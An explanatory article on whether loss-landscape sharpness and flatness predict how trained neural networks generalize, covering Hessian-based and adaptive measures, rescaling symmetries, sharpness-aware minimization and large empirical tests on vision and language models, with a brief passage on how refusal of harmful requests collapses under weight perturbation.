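# Do loss landscape properties predict how trained models behave?

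## What a loss landscape is and what it could predict

The loss landscape of a neural network is its error on a fixed dataset as a function of its parameters. Training moves the network towards lower error and stops at one point in this landscape. Around that point, the error may rise steeply or gently, in a few directions or in many. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks in flat regions, where the error rises gently, do better on new data. Researchers have since looked for links between the local shape of the landscape and many other properties, from resistance to manipulated inputs to the loss of safety training, and several of the proposed links have failed in larger experiments.

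### Networks, training and test data

A neural network is a program that passes an input through layers of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. Each weight is a number, and a large language model has billions of them. Changing the weights changes what the program computes.

Training searches for weights that give a low loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word (strictly, the next word fragment), and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The training algorithm repeatedly computes the loss on a batch of examples and makes a small change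 to each weight to lower it.

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as radiology reports or examples of how to refuse a dangerous request.

A network can reach a low loss on its training data by memorizing them, so researchers keep some examples out of training and use them as test data. Generalization means doing well on those examples, and the generalization gap is the difference between test error and training error. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source than the training data. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals might be tested on pencil drawings, and two classifiers with equal scores on new photographs may score very differently on the drawings.

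### The shape around a trained network

For a network with two weights, the loss landscape is a surface, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. Real networks have far too many weights to plot this way, so researchers plot slices. They pick a direction δ, move the weights θ along it by a varying amount α, and plot the loss L(θ + αδ) against α. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) plotted such slices at successive points in pretraining for models with 170 million weights. The valley in the slice widened during the early phase.

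The gradient is the list of first derivatives of the loss, one per weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and training moves the weights the opposite way. At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero however steep the walls are, so measuring their steepness requires the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. Moving the weights from a minimum by a small displacement d raises the loss by about ½ dᵀHd. The eigenvectors of H are directions whose contributions to this increase add separately, and the curvature along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue.

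A network with two weights, u and v, might have the loss L(u,v) = (100u² + v²)/2, which has its minimum at u = v = 0. The Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and its eigenvectors point along the two axes. A step of 0.1 from the minimum along u raises the loss by 100 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.5. A step of the same length along v raises it by 0.005, a hundred times less.

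If the network has 998 more weights, each with the same gentle curvature as v, a step of 0.1 in a random direction raises the loss by only about 0.0055 on average, because nearly all of the step falls on gentle directions. A step of the same length along u still raises it by 0.5. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small random step raises the loss, on average, by half the step's squared length times the average eigenvalue. Real networks are typically more extreme than this example, with a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses this to move the weights a long way while the outputs stay almost the same.

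Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move, and flatness is its opposite. Sharpness can be calculated with several formulas, which can give conflicting results for the same network.

A basin is a connected region around a solution in which the loss, or some stated behavior, stays within a chosen limit. Its size depends on that limit. In the two-weight example, a limit of 0.005 gives an ellipse that reaches 0.1 from the center along v and only 0.01 along u, and a limit of 0.5 makes it ten times larger in both directions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that one earlier definition, the points in a "neighborhood" of the minimum with loss below a cutoff, doesn't specify the neighborhood. Their own definition includes only the points that a straight line from the solution reaches without the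 loss crossing the cutoff. "Basin" can also mean, more loosely, the entire region from which training would descend to the same low-loss area, and that region can be far larger.

### One set of weights, many landscapes

A loss landscape depends on the dataset and the scoring rule as well as the network. The same network has one landscape for next-word prediction and another for refusing harmful requests, and a change to its weights that doesn't affect one loss can greatly increase the other.

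In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. They added increasingly large random changes to the weights and counted how often the models still refused a set of 80 harmful requests. Refusal held steady within a region around the original weights, then collapsed almost like a step function. General ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually from there.

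The choice of data affects a loss landscape's curvature even when the scoring rule stays fixed. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. They measured how far the weights could move in the direction that training on mostly mathematical text would push them before the loss on each of several datasets began to rise. The curvature they inferred was about ten times higher for ordinary web text, which the model was pretrained on, than for the other tasks.

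The shape of the landscape also depends on the scoring rule. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found flat-bottomed basins with abrupt edges when they marked each generated answer right or wrong, but a smooth surface when they scored likelihoods. Part of the explanation is that an answer's probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.6 without changing which answer the model prints. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because inside the basin the wording often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

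A right-or-wrong score moves in jumps, so it has no useful gradient or Hessian. Measuring the curvature of a behavior therefore requires a smooth substitute. A common one is the KL divergence, which measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. For old probabilities p and new probabilities q, it is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all possible outputs. Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability 0.9 and, after a change to its weights, with probability 0.5. The KL divergence from old to new is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero only if the probabilities are identical. Computing it requires a set of prompts but no correct answers, which is one reason Scherlis and Belrose prefer it to the loss.

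The KL divergence of a model from itself is zero and can never be negative, so the trained weights are always at a minimum of their own KL landscape, even if training stopped short of a minimum of the loss. The Fisher information is the curvature at that point. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) describes it as the Hessian of the KL divergence at the current weights. Like any Hessian, it depends on the data. Springer and colleagues give each skill, such as refusing harmful requests or answering medical questions accurately, its own Fisher matrix F, averaged over prompts that call for that skill. After a small displacement d, the loss of the skill is about ½ dᵀFd, which is the two-weight calculation with F in place of H. This formula assumes that the original model already answers those prompts ideally. Springer and colleagues call that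 an idealization, but they extend their main results to weaker conditions.

### What "predict" can mean

Most predictions about new data assume that the test landscape is roughly the training landscape shifted slightly sideways, since test data resemble the training data without being identical. If the lowest point moves by 0.1 along v, the two-weight network's loss rises by 0.005; if it moves by 0.1 along u, the loss rises by 0.5. A shift therefore raises the loss less where the landscape is flatter, which implies that networks at flatter minima should do better on new data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) concludes that researchers should rethink this argument, because the correlation appears within some restricted groups of networks but disappears when one compares all of them jointly.

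A disagreement like that is hard to settle without saying what would count as prediction. Four standards apply to every measurement in the sections that follow:

1. Raw correlation: across a collection of models, the measurement and the behavior rise and fall together.
2. Matched correlation: they still do so among models with the same training loss and the same settings, such as size or learning rate (the length of each training step).
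3. Intervention: changing the geometry on purpose changes the behavior.
4. Forecast: someone uses the measurement to say what a model will do before anyone has tested it.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known study of correlations, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings, and computed about 40 measures for each network. They compared each measure with the generalization gap using Kendall's τ, which depends on how often the network with the higher measure in a pair also has the larger gap. It equals 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if it is true of none, and about 0 if the measure and the gap are unrelated.

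A raw τ can mislead when a confounder, some third factor, affects both the measurement and the behavior. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical measure that depends on a network's number of layers and is otherwise random. Depth affects generalization, so the measure reaches τ = 0.362 on their networks, although it contains no information about what any of them learned. When they compare only networks that differ in a single setting, and then average over the settings, the score drops to 0.11. A sharpness measure that happened to rise with depth would also have a misleadingly high raw τ. Jiang and colleagues also stopped every training run at the same training loss, because a half-trained network may differ from a finished one in both curvature and generalization gap.

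Even with matching, averages can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each measure by its worst setting instead of its mean. None beat a coin flip by this standard, and for each measure there was some change to the experiment whose effect on generalization it got backwards every time. The test is harsh, and most of the measures did handle changes in the amount of training data well. But a measure that works on average and fails completely in one setting is a poor guide for anyone who doesn't know whether they are in that setting.

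Changing flatness directly gives better evidence about causes than only measuring it. A good test case is grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples, stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, found that a form of flatness consistently predicted when the switch would come, and they called it potentially necessary for generalization. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, then trained small transformers (the network type behind most language models) on modular addition using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks flatter solutions by lowering the loss at a nearby worst-case point. SAM alone made the networks much flatter, but they kept memorizing. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, did lead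 to generalization, and adding SAM to it brought the switch up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data. In these networks, therefore, flatness alone was not enough to start generalization, but pushing for it sped up the generalization that weight decay produced.

SAM may change more than flatness, so a positive result does not prove that flatness caused it. Negative results are also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that ordinary training may already push the measure in the desired direction, in which case pushing it further adds nothing even if the measure matters.

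A forecast can succeed without this causal knowledge. A falling barometer predicts a storm, even though moving its needle would not change the weather. Kalra and colleagues give an example from language models. They wanted to teach OLMo-2 7B more mathematics without eroding its general knowledge. The usual remedy is to mix some of the old web text into the new training data. Their curvature measurements, which required no training, pointed to a mix with about 70 percent web text. When they trained the model on a range of mixes, about 60 percent gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge. The forecast was close enough to be useful, but this is a single comparison on one model. Both numbers also appeared in the same paper, so readers cannot check that the forecast came first.

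A forecast also has to be more useful than running the test. A held-out test set already gives a precise estimate of accuracy on ordinary new data, as Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge, so measuring curvature adds little in practice. It would be much more useful when the test is hard to run or not yet possible, such as before a long fine-tuning run or for a behavior that appears only on inputs nobody has thought to try.

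## How sharpness is measured and why rescaling changes it

Most studies measure sharpness in one of four ways: the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the trace of the Hessian, the worst rise in loss within a fixed distance of the trained weights, or the average rise under random noise. Rescaling a network's weights can raise any of these a hundredfold without changing the network's outputs. Several newer measures are designed to correct this flaw, but each works for only some kinds of rescaling.

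### Four definitions

The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature along the steepest direction. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For the thousand-weight network described earlier, λmax is 100 and the trace is 1,099. Most of the trace comes from the gentle directions, which λmax leaves out.

Worst-case sharpness is the largest value of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) over all displacements δ no longer than a radius ρ. Average-case sharpness is the mean of the same difference when δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. When θ is a minimum and the displacements are small, worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ²λmax and average-case sharpness is about ½σ²tr(H).

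Away from a minimum, the slope of the loss can also affect measured sharpness. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* shows that the slope cancels out of average-case sharpness, because noise moves the weights uphill as often as downhill. Worst-case sharpness still depends on the slope, and for a small radius ρ it is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. If training stopped early, worst-case sharpness at a small radius therefore mostly measures the remaining slope rather than the curvature.

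At larger distances, the Hessian formulas become inaccurate, and the measured rise in loss contains information the Hessian lacks. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) found that the two kinds of measure can differ substantially in how well they explain generalization, so it computes both.

### What they cost on large models

The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, but software can compute Hv for a chosen vector v without writing out H. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H turns it towards the direction of greatest curvature, and the factor by which it grows at each multiplication approaches λmax. To estimate the trace, one averages vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1.

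Even finding λmax is usually impractical for language models. Kalra and colleagues point out that the computation can take hundreds of multiplications and may not converge, and that Flash Attention, a fast routine widely used in training, typically has no code for second derivatives. Most existing studies have therefore used networks with around ten million weights.

The finite-distance measures avoid second derivatives. Finding the worst case requires a search that repeatedly steps uphill while staying within the radius. *A Modern Look* reports that about 20 steps are typically enough, and each needs a gradient. The average case is simpler because it needs only forward passes, which means running the model on some data and recording the loss. Both measures are feasible for models with billions of weights.

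A newer measure, critical sharpness, takes even less compute. In a parabola-shaped valley of curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If η is greater than 2/λ, the step overshoots so far that the loss goes up. Kalra and colleagues use this relation to estimate curvature. They find the smallest learning rate η_c at which the next training update would raise the loss, and define critical sharpness as 2/η_c. To find η_c, they double or halve the learning rate until they bracket it, then narrow the bracket by bisection. This usually takes five or six forward passes.

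For plain gradient descent in a quadratic landscape, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, not the largest one, λmax. Each eigenvalue is weighted by the square of the gradient's component along its eigenvector. In the two-weight network with curvatures 100 and 1, critical sharpness is 50.5 where the gradient has equal components along both axes. It is 1 where the gradient points only along the gentle axis, because the steep axis then has zero weight.

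The two measures also diverged in Kalra and colleagues' small image classifiers. When each training step used the full dataset, λmax rose from early in training, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. The measures agreed better in small language models trained with Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size. In those models, critical sharpness followed the top eigenvalue of a Hessian rescaled to match Adam's steps. In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell quickly early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the later stage on curated data. Curvature can therefore be tracked in a model with seven billion weights, but only along the path that training takes.

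### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that most definitions of flatness fail for networks built from relu units. A relu unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing the weights out of it by 10 cancels the change.

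A simple example is the network w₂·relu(w₁·x), trained on a single example with x = 1 and correct answer y = 1. For positive w₁, its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and compute the same function for every x. At any zero-loss point, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1, so its eigenvalues are w₁² + w₂² and 0. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). It differs because w₁ multiplies any change to w₂. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output by 0.1 at (1, 1) and by 1 at (10, 0.1).

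Each of the four definitions gives the two networks different scores. The table's last column shows adaptive sharpness, a corrected version that gives both networks the same score.

| Measure | Plain, at (1, 1) | Plain, at (10, 0.1) | Adaptive, at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 2 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 | 2 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Average rise, σ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

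Critical sharpness has the same problem under plain gradient descent. Near either solution, the gradient points along the steep direction, so the measure is about 2 for one network and about 100 for the other.

Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of a relu network with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent whose λmax, and therefore trace, is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Rescaling can also raise worst-case sharpness, by shrinking a layer until its distance from zero is less than ρ. The search can then set that layer to zero, which leaves a network that gives the same output for every input. Measuring the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, by contrast, makes all minima equally flat, because the rescaled copies of each minimum extend without limit and make the volume infinite.

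Therefore, if one minimum generalizes better than another, the better one has an equivalent that is sharper than the worse one. This means no rule like "flatter networks generalize better" can hold for these measures across all possible weights. Dinh and colleagues' proofs don't rule out that such a rule could hold for the weights that training finds, if training keeps the layers in similar proportion, but this has to be tested empirically.

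Their paper also makes the broader point that sharpness depends on how the weights are expressed. Recording a weight in units a tenth as large divides the loss's curvature along that weight by 100, and more elaborate changes of variable can make almost any chosen minimum look flat or sharp. A sharpness value therefore means little unless the parametrization is given too.

### Scaling each perturbation to its weight

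The standard fix is adaptive sharpness, in which the allowed movement of each weight scales with its size. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, along with a version of sharpness-aware minimization that uses it. The worst-case version searches over displacements δ for which the vector of ratios δᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. For small ρ, this amounts to multiplying the Hessian entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ| before finding the top eigenvalue. At (10, 0.1), the Hessian entries 0.01, 1, 1 and 100 are multiplied by 100, 1, 1 and 0.01, so all four become 1. This is the same matrix as at (1, 1), and its top eigenvalue is 2.

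Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of individual weights that doesn't change the loss. In their image classifiers, it had a much higher rank correlation with the generalization gap than plain sharpness did, which suggests that differences in scale matter among networks that training produces. It takes about as much computation as plain sharpness.

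Adaptive sharpness doesn't account for shifts in biases, the constants a layer adds to its outputs. Kwon and colleagues note that biases can shift without affecting the loss, and that they need perturbations of a fixed size instead. Adaptive sharpness also depends on a classifier's confidence. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its final layer by a large number doesn't change its chosen labels but drives both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. *A Modern Look* addresses this by standardizing the classifier's raw scores before computing the loss.

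### Symmetries in transformers

Transformers also allow a much larger set of weight changes that leave the model's outputs the same. An attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each position in the text, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. The weights affect this dot product only through the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, so one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the key matrix. Adaptive sharpness corrects for scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor, but not for changes that mix the coordinates.

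Suppose, as a toy example, that the score is q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and the loss is half the squared difference between the score and 1. Setting both q and k to (1, 0) gives zero loss, and rotating both by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), keeps it at zero. The plain λmax is 2 at both points. The adaptive version drops from 2 to 1, so here the correction creates a difference that is absent from the plain measure.

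The value and output matrices of an attention layer have the same freedom. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that if a layer's four matrices are all d by d, 2d² of its 4d² weights are redundant. In layers with several attention heads, each head has this freedom separately, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that the heads can also be swapped without changing the layer's output. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a small change to the weights as a product of two thin matrices, has the same freedom.

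Da Silva and colleagues remove the ambiguity by treating all equivalent weight settings as a single point in a new space, called a quotient. Their measure, geodesic sharpness, is the largest rise in loss within a given radius in this space. They move the weights only in directions that change the function, and along geodesics, the curved equivalent of straight lines. Keeping only the first-order part of these paths gives adaptive sharpness. They know of no exact formula for the paths in attention layers, so there they use a second-order approximation, which needs gradients but no Hessian.

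Removing the symmetries doesn't produce a single correct measure of sharpness, because we still have to choose how to measure distance. Da Silva and colleagues try two ways of measuring distance that both respect the symmetries, and get different formulas for sharpness on a simple linear model. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also defines flatness on a quotient, which removes the symmetries from rescaling and swapping hidden units, and proves that this flatness is linked to generalization.

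Symmetries also add flat directions. In the network w₂·relu(w₁·x), the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every solution because w₁ can grow while w₂ shrinks to compensate, leaving the network's output unchanged. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) shows that such flat directions come partly from the way the weights represent the function. A count of near-zero eigenvalues therefore overstates how many directions change the function while barely affecting the loss.

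### Relative flatness and its proxy

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, avoid the problem of comparing layers by looking at only one. They treat everything before that layer as a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers, called features. Changing the features by a small percentage has the same effect as changing the layer's weights by a corresponding percentage. Relative flatness measures how sensitive the loss is to such changes by combining the layer's curvature with the size of its weights. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper solution. For w₂ in the toy network, relative flatness is the curvature, w₁², times the squared weight, w₂², which equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

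The link to generalization requires the network to be at a local minimum, the training data to be representative, and inputs with similar features to have the same label. Petzka and colleagues argue that the label condition is reasonable for image classification.

For the last layer of a classifier, with weight matrix W, features h and predicted probabilities p, the trace of the layer's Hessian is ‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²). *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) derives the corresponding exact trace for the final convolutional layer of some image networks. Several researchers have multiplied this trace by ‖W‖², the sum of the squared weights, as a proxy for relative flatness. The proxy takes little compute and is never smaller than the exact relative flatness.

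*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, September 2026) proved that this proxy depends on more than what the network computes. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all class scores equally. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the same output after an equal shift, so the predictions and the exact relative flatness stay the same. But ‖W‖² changes, and adding a large enough vector makes the proxy arbitrarily large.

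With two classes, a single feature equal to 1, and weights 0 and 0.693, the probabilities are one third and two thirds. The exact relative flatness is 0.107 and the proxy is 0.214. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the exact value at 0.107 but raises the proxy to about 95. Even fixing one class's weights at zero, a common convention that the original weights here follow, doubles the proxy on average compared with subtracting the mean row of the weight matrix from every row. Opazo proves that subtracting the mean row gives the lowest value the proxy can take for a given function, and recommends it as a repair. The repaired proxy is well defined, but in ten small transformers trained on modular addition it was more than 100 times the exact value.

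The result affects two earlier studies but not exact relative flatness. One is the grokking study by Han and colleagues, who used the proxy as a training penalty to push networks away from flat solutions and found that generalization came later. Such a penalty can have different effects on networks that make identical predictions. Opazo made 45 pairs of models with matching predictions, shifted one model in each pair so that its proxy was 100 times larger, and trained both for one step with the penalty. Afterward, the predictions differed in every pair, but they still matched when the penalty used the repaired proxy. Training can also reduce the penalty by enlarging the shared vector, without making the network sharper.

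A hundredfold shift is artificial. In five ordinary image classifiers, the proxy started only 10 to 12 percent above its repaired value, and weight decay shrank the gap, so the error may be small when the proxy is only used to rank normally trained networks. Causal claims are more doubtful. In Opazo's longer runs on images, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points and removing it restored the lost accuracy, but the runs didn't consistently show networks memorizing first and generalizing later. Han and colleagues had suggested that exact relative flatness might be necessary for generalization, and these runs don't settle whether it is.

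The other affected study is by Walter and colleagues (2026), who used the proxy to certify how far an input can change before the loss rises by a set amount. Their certificate has a separate error, because it leaves out the gradients of individual examples. These gradients cancel out at a minimum of the average loss, but each need not be zero. Opazo gives an example where the loss rises by more than 210 times what the certificate's formula allows.

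## Does sharpness predict accuracy on new data?

Sharpness often predicts accuracy on new data among networks that share an architecture, a dataset and most of their training settings. In broader comparisons the correlation is usually weak, and in several the sharper networks do better. Most of the evidence that flatter networks do better dates from 1997 to 2021 and comes from small image classifiers. The weak and reversed correlations appeared when researchers tested transformers, fine-tuning and out-of-distribution data.

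### The case for flatness, 1997 to 2021

The flat-minima hypothesis is that networks at flatter minima do better on new data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber based it on description length, the number of bits it takes to write a network down. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and loss (100u² + v²)/2, where each weight lies between −1 and 1 and rounding a weight may add at most 0.005 to the loss. Then u must be correct to within 0.01, which takes about 6.6 bits, but v only to within 0.1, which takes about 3.3. Flat directions therefore make the description shorter. Under the principle of minimum description length, the shorter of two descriptions that fit the data equally well should do better on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for every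 weight.

PAC-Bayes bounds give a second argument. They are mathematical guarantees about a network with random noise in its weights. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, list a version that the large comparisons of measures have used:

gap ≤ √[ (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/p) + 10) / n ]

The left side is the noisy network's average generalization gap. On the right, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of training examples, and p is the probability that the guarantee fails. A flat network tolerates a larger σ before its training error rises, and a larger σ lowers the bound. With 50,000 examples, ‖w‖² = 400 and p = 0.05, the bound is 0.45 at σ = 0.1 and 0.22 at σ = 0.2.

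This bound only limits how large the gap can be, so a network with a higher bound can still have a smaller gap. Some quantities in such bounds are misleading. For example, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples a type of model can label in every possible way, usually correlates with generalization in the opposite direction from what its bound suggests.

Nitish Keskar and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments in 2016, varying the batch size, which is the number of examples used to compute each gradient. Networks trained with large batches ended up at sharper minima and did worse on test data. The usual explanation is that small batches give noisier gradients, and the noise moves the weights out of sharp minima. Fan, Sandlund and Ko reproduced the pattern in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), using networks of about 235,000 weights trained on MNIST, a collection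 of handwritten digits. In their large comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked PAC-Bayes measures and some sharpness measures ahead of many measures based on the size of the weights.

In 2021 Pierre Foret and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each step of SAM goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at the current weights w.
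2. Move uphill by a fixed distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖. For small ρ, this is roughly the worst point within that distance.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step from there, using the second gradient.

In the two-weight network at u = 0.1 and v = 1, the gradient is (10, 1). With ρ = 0.05, the uphill move is almost entirely along u, and the second gradient is about (15, 1). SAM therefore descends about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary training along u, the steep direction, and at almost the same speed along v. In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, and this extra push tends to move the weights toward regions where the loss rises less steeply. SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one. It raised accuracy on standard image tasks, and later work found it especially helpful for vision transformers, which process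 an image as a sequence of patches.

### Tests on transformers and fine-tuned models

Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the broadest test of the hypothesis on modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Their main measure, worst-case adaptive sharpness, was the largest increase in loss when each weight could change by at most a small fraction of its own size (0.2 percent in the two large image experiments). They compared only networks with the same architecture, and always on the same training examples.

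The study tested two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness and test error rise and fall together. The weak one is that the flattest networks generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. Neither held in any of the settings tested.

Andriushchenko and colleagues first studied 56 vision transformers with about 86 million weights each, trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The networks differed in weight decay, in how strongly training distorted the images, and in whether training randomly switched off parts of the network. Their test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. When the researchers standardized the networks' raw scores, sharpness clearly separated the networks trained with random switching-off from the rest, but there was no corresponding difference in test error between the two groups. Without the standardization, the flattest networks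 tended to have the highest error on both ordinary and out-of-distribution test images.

Results for fine-tuning were similar. The test used 71 copies of CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with captions, that were fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings, plus the original model. Sharpness did not predict which copies had the lowest ImageNet error. On three out-of-distribution sets (artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong), flatter copies did consistently worse.

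The third test used BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights, the largest network in the study. It compared 50 copies trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the new output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. All 50 did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 percent on one set of sentences designed to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. This is the most damaging result for using sharpness to predict accuracy, because ordinary test scores did not distinguish the copies and a geometric measure that did would have been useful.

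The older findings may have depended on small images, convolutional networks or a training error close to zero. To check, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s, an older type of convolutional network, and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They kept only networks with at most 1 percent training error and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same image distortions, sharpness and test error correlated strongly. Across all the ResNets, the correlation fell to 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same distortions, and one version of the measure gave −0.68. Some networks had the same test error although their sharpness differed tenfold.

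### The learning rate as a confounder

Much of this pattern may come from the learning rate, η. Critical sharpness relies on gradient steps overshooting once the curvature exceeds 2/η. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that when networks are trained by plain gradient descent on the full dataset, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. They called this regime the edge of stability. If the curvature goes higher, the weights swing back and forth across the valley by growing amounts until they reach a wider part, where the curvature is lower.

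A learning rate of 0.01 therefore leads to a top eigenvalue near 200, and a learning rate of 0.1 to one near 20. Two networks can differ tenfold in sharpness because they were trained with different learning rates, regardless of what they learned. The exact value applies to full-batch gradient descent, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose in their ResNets, vision transformers and fine-tuned CLIP models.

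A high learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, so the flatter ResNets generalize better. But in fine-tuning, large steps overwrite features that the model learned from a much bigger and more varied dataset, which lowers accuracy on unusual images. The flatter CLIP models had larger learning rates, which would explain why they did worse on sketches and artworks. The BERT models also fit this explanation, because they all had the same learning rate and the correlation was close to zero.

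The confounder also weakens the older evidence. Batch size, momentum and weight decay, like the learning rate, affect how noisy the training steps are. If a study varies all of them across thousands of networks, its results may be repeated measurements of a single trend.

### Choosing the measure and the layer

To see whether a better definition of sharpness could predict accuracy on new data, Andriushchenko and colleagues analyzed a linear model simple enough to solve, in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness at a minimum of the loss equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value.

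Suppose coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both fit the training data. The first solution is flatter by the average-case measure (1 versus 2), while the second is flatter by the worst-case measure (0.5 versus 1). The first is the better guess if only a few inputs matter, and the second is better if all of them matter a little, so the right measure depends on the data. On a task where 90 percent of the true coefficients were zero, the average-case measure reached a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss across 200 such models. Nobody knows how to choose the right measure for a transformer trained on photographs.

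The sharpness of the whole network may also hide what happens in individual layers. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) studied nine fine-tuned CLIP models. A known way to keep such models robust is to move their weights partway back along a straight line to the original model. For some of the nine, accuracy on hard photographs peaked partway along this line, above the original model's accuracy, while for others no point on the line was better than the original. Whole-network sharpness did not predict which models would improve on the original.

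Layer-wise sharpness was a better predictor. In the models whose accuracy improved, at least one layer had near-zero sharpness at the point where accuracy peaked and began to fall. In the models that failed, a layer already had near-zero sharpness at the original model's end of the interpolation line. Setting a random half of the weights in such layers to zero before interpolating prevented accuracy from collapsing in two failing models.

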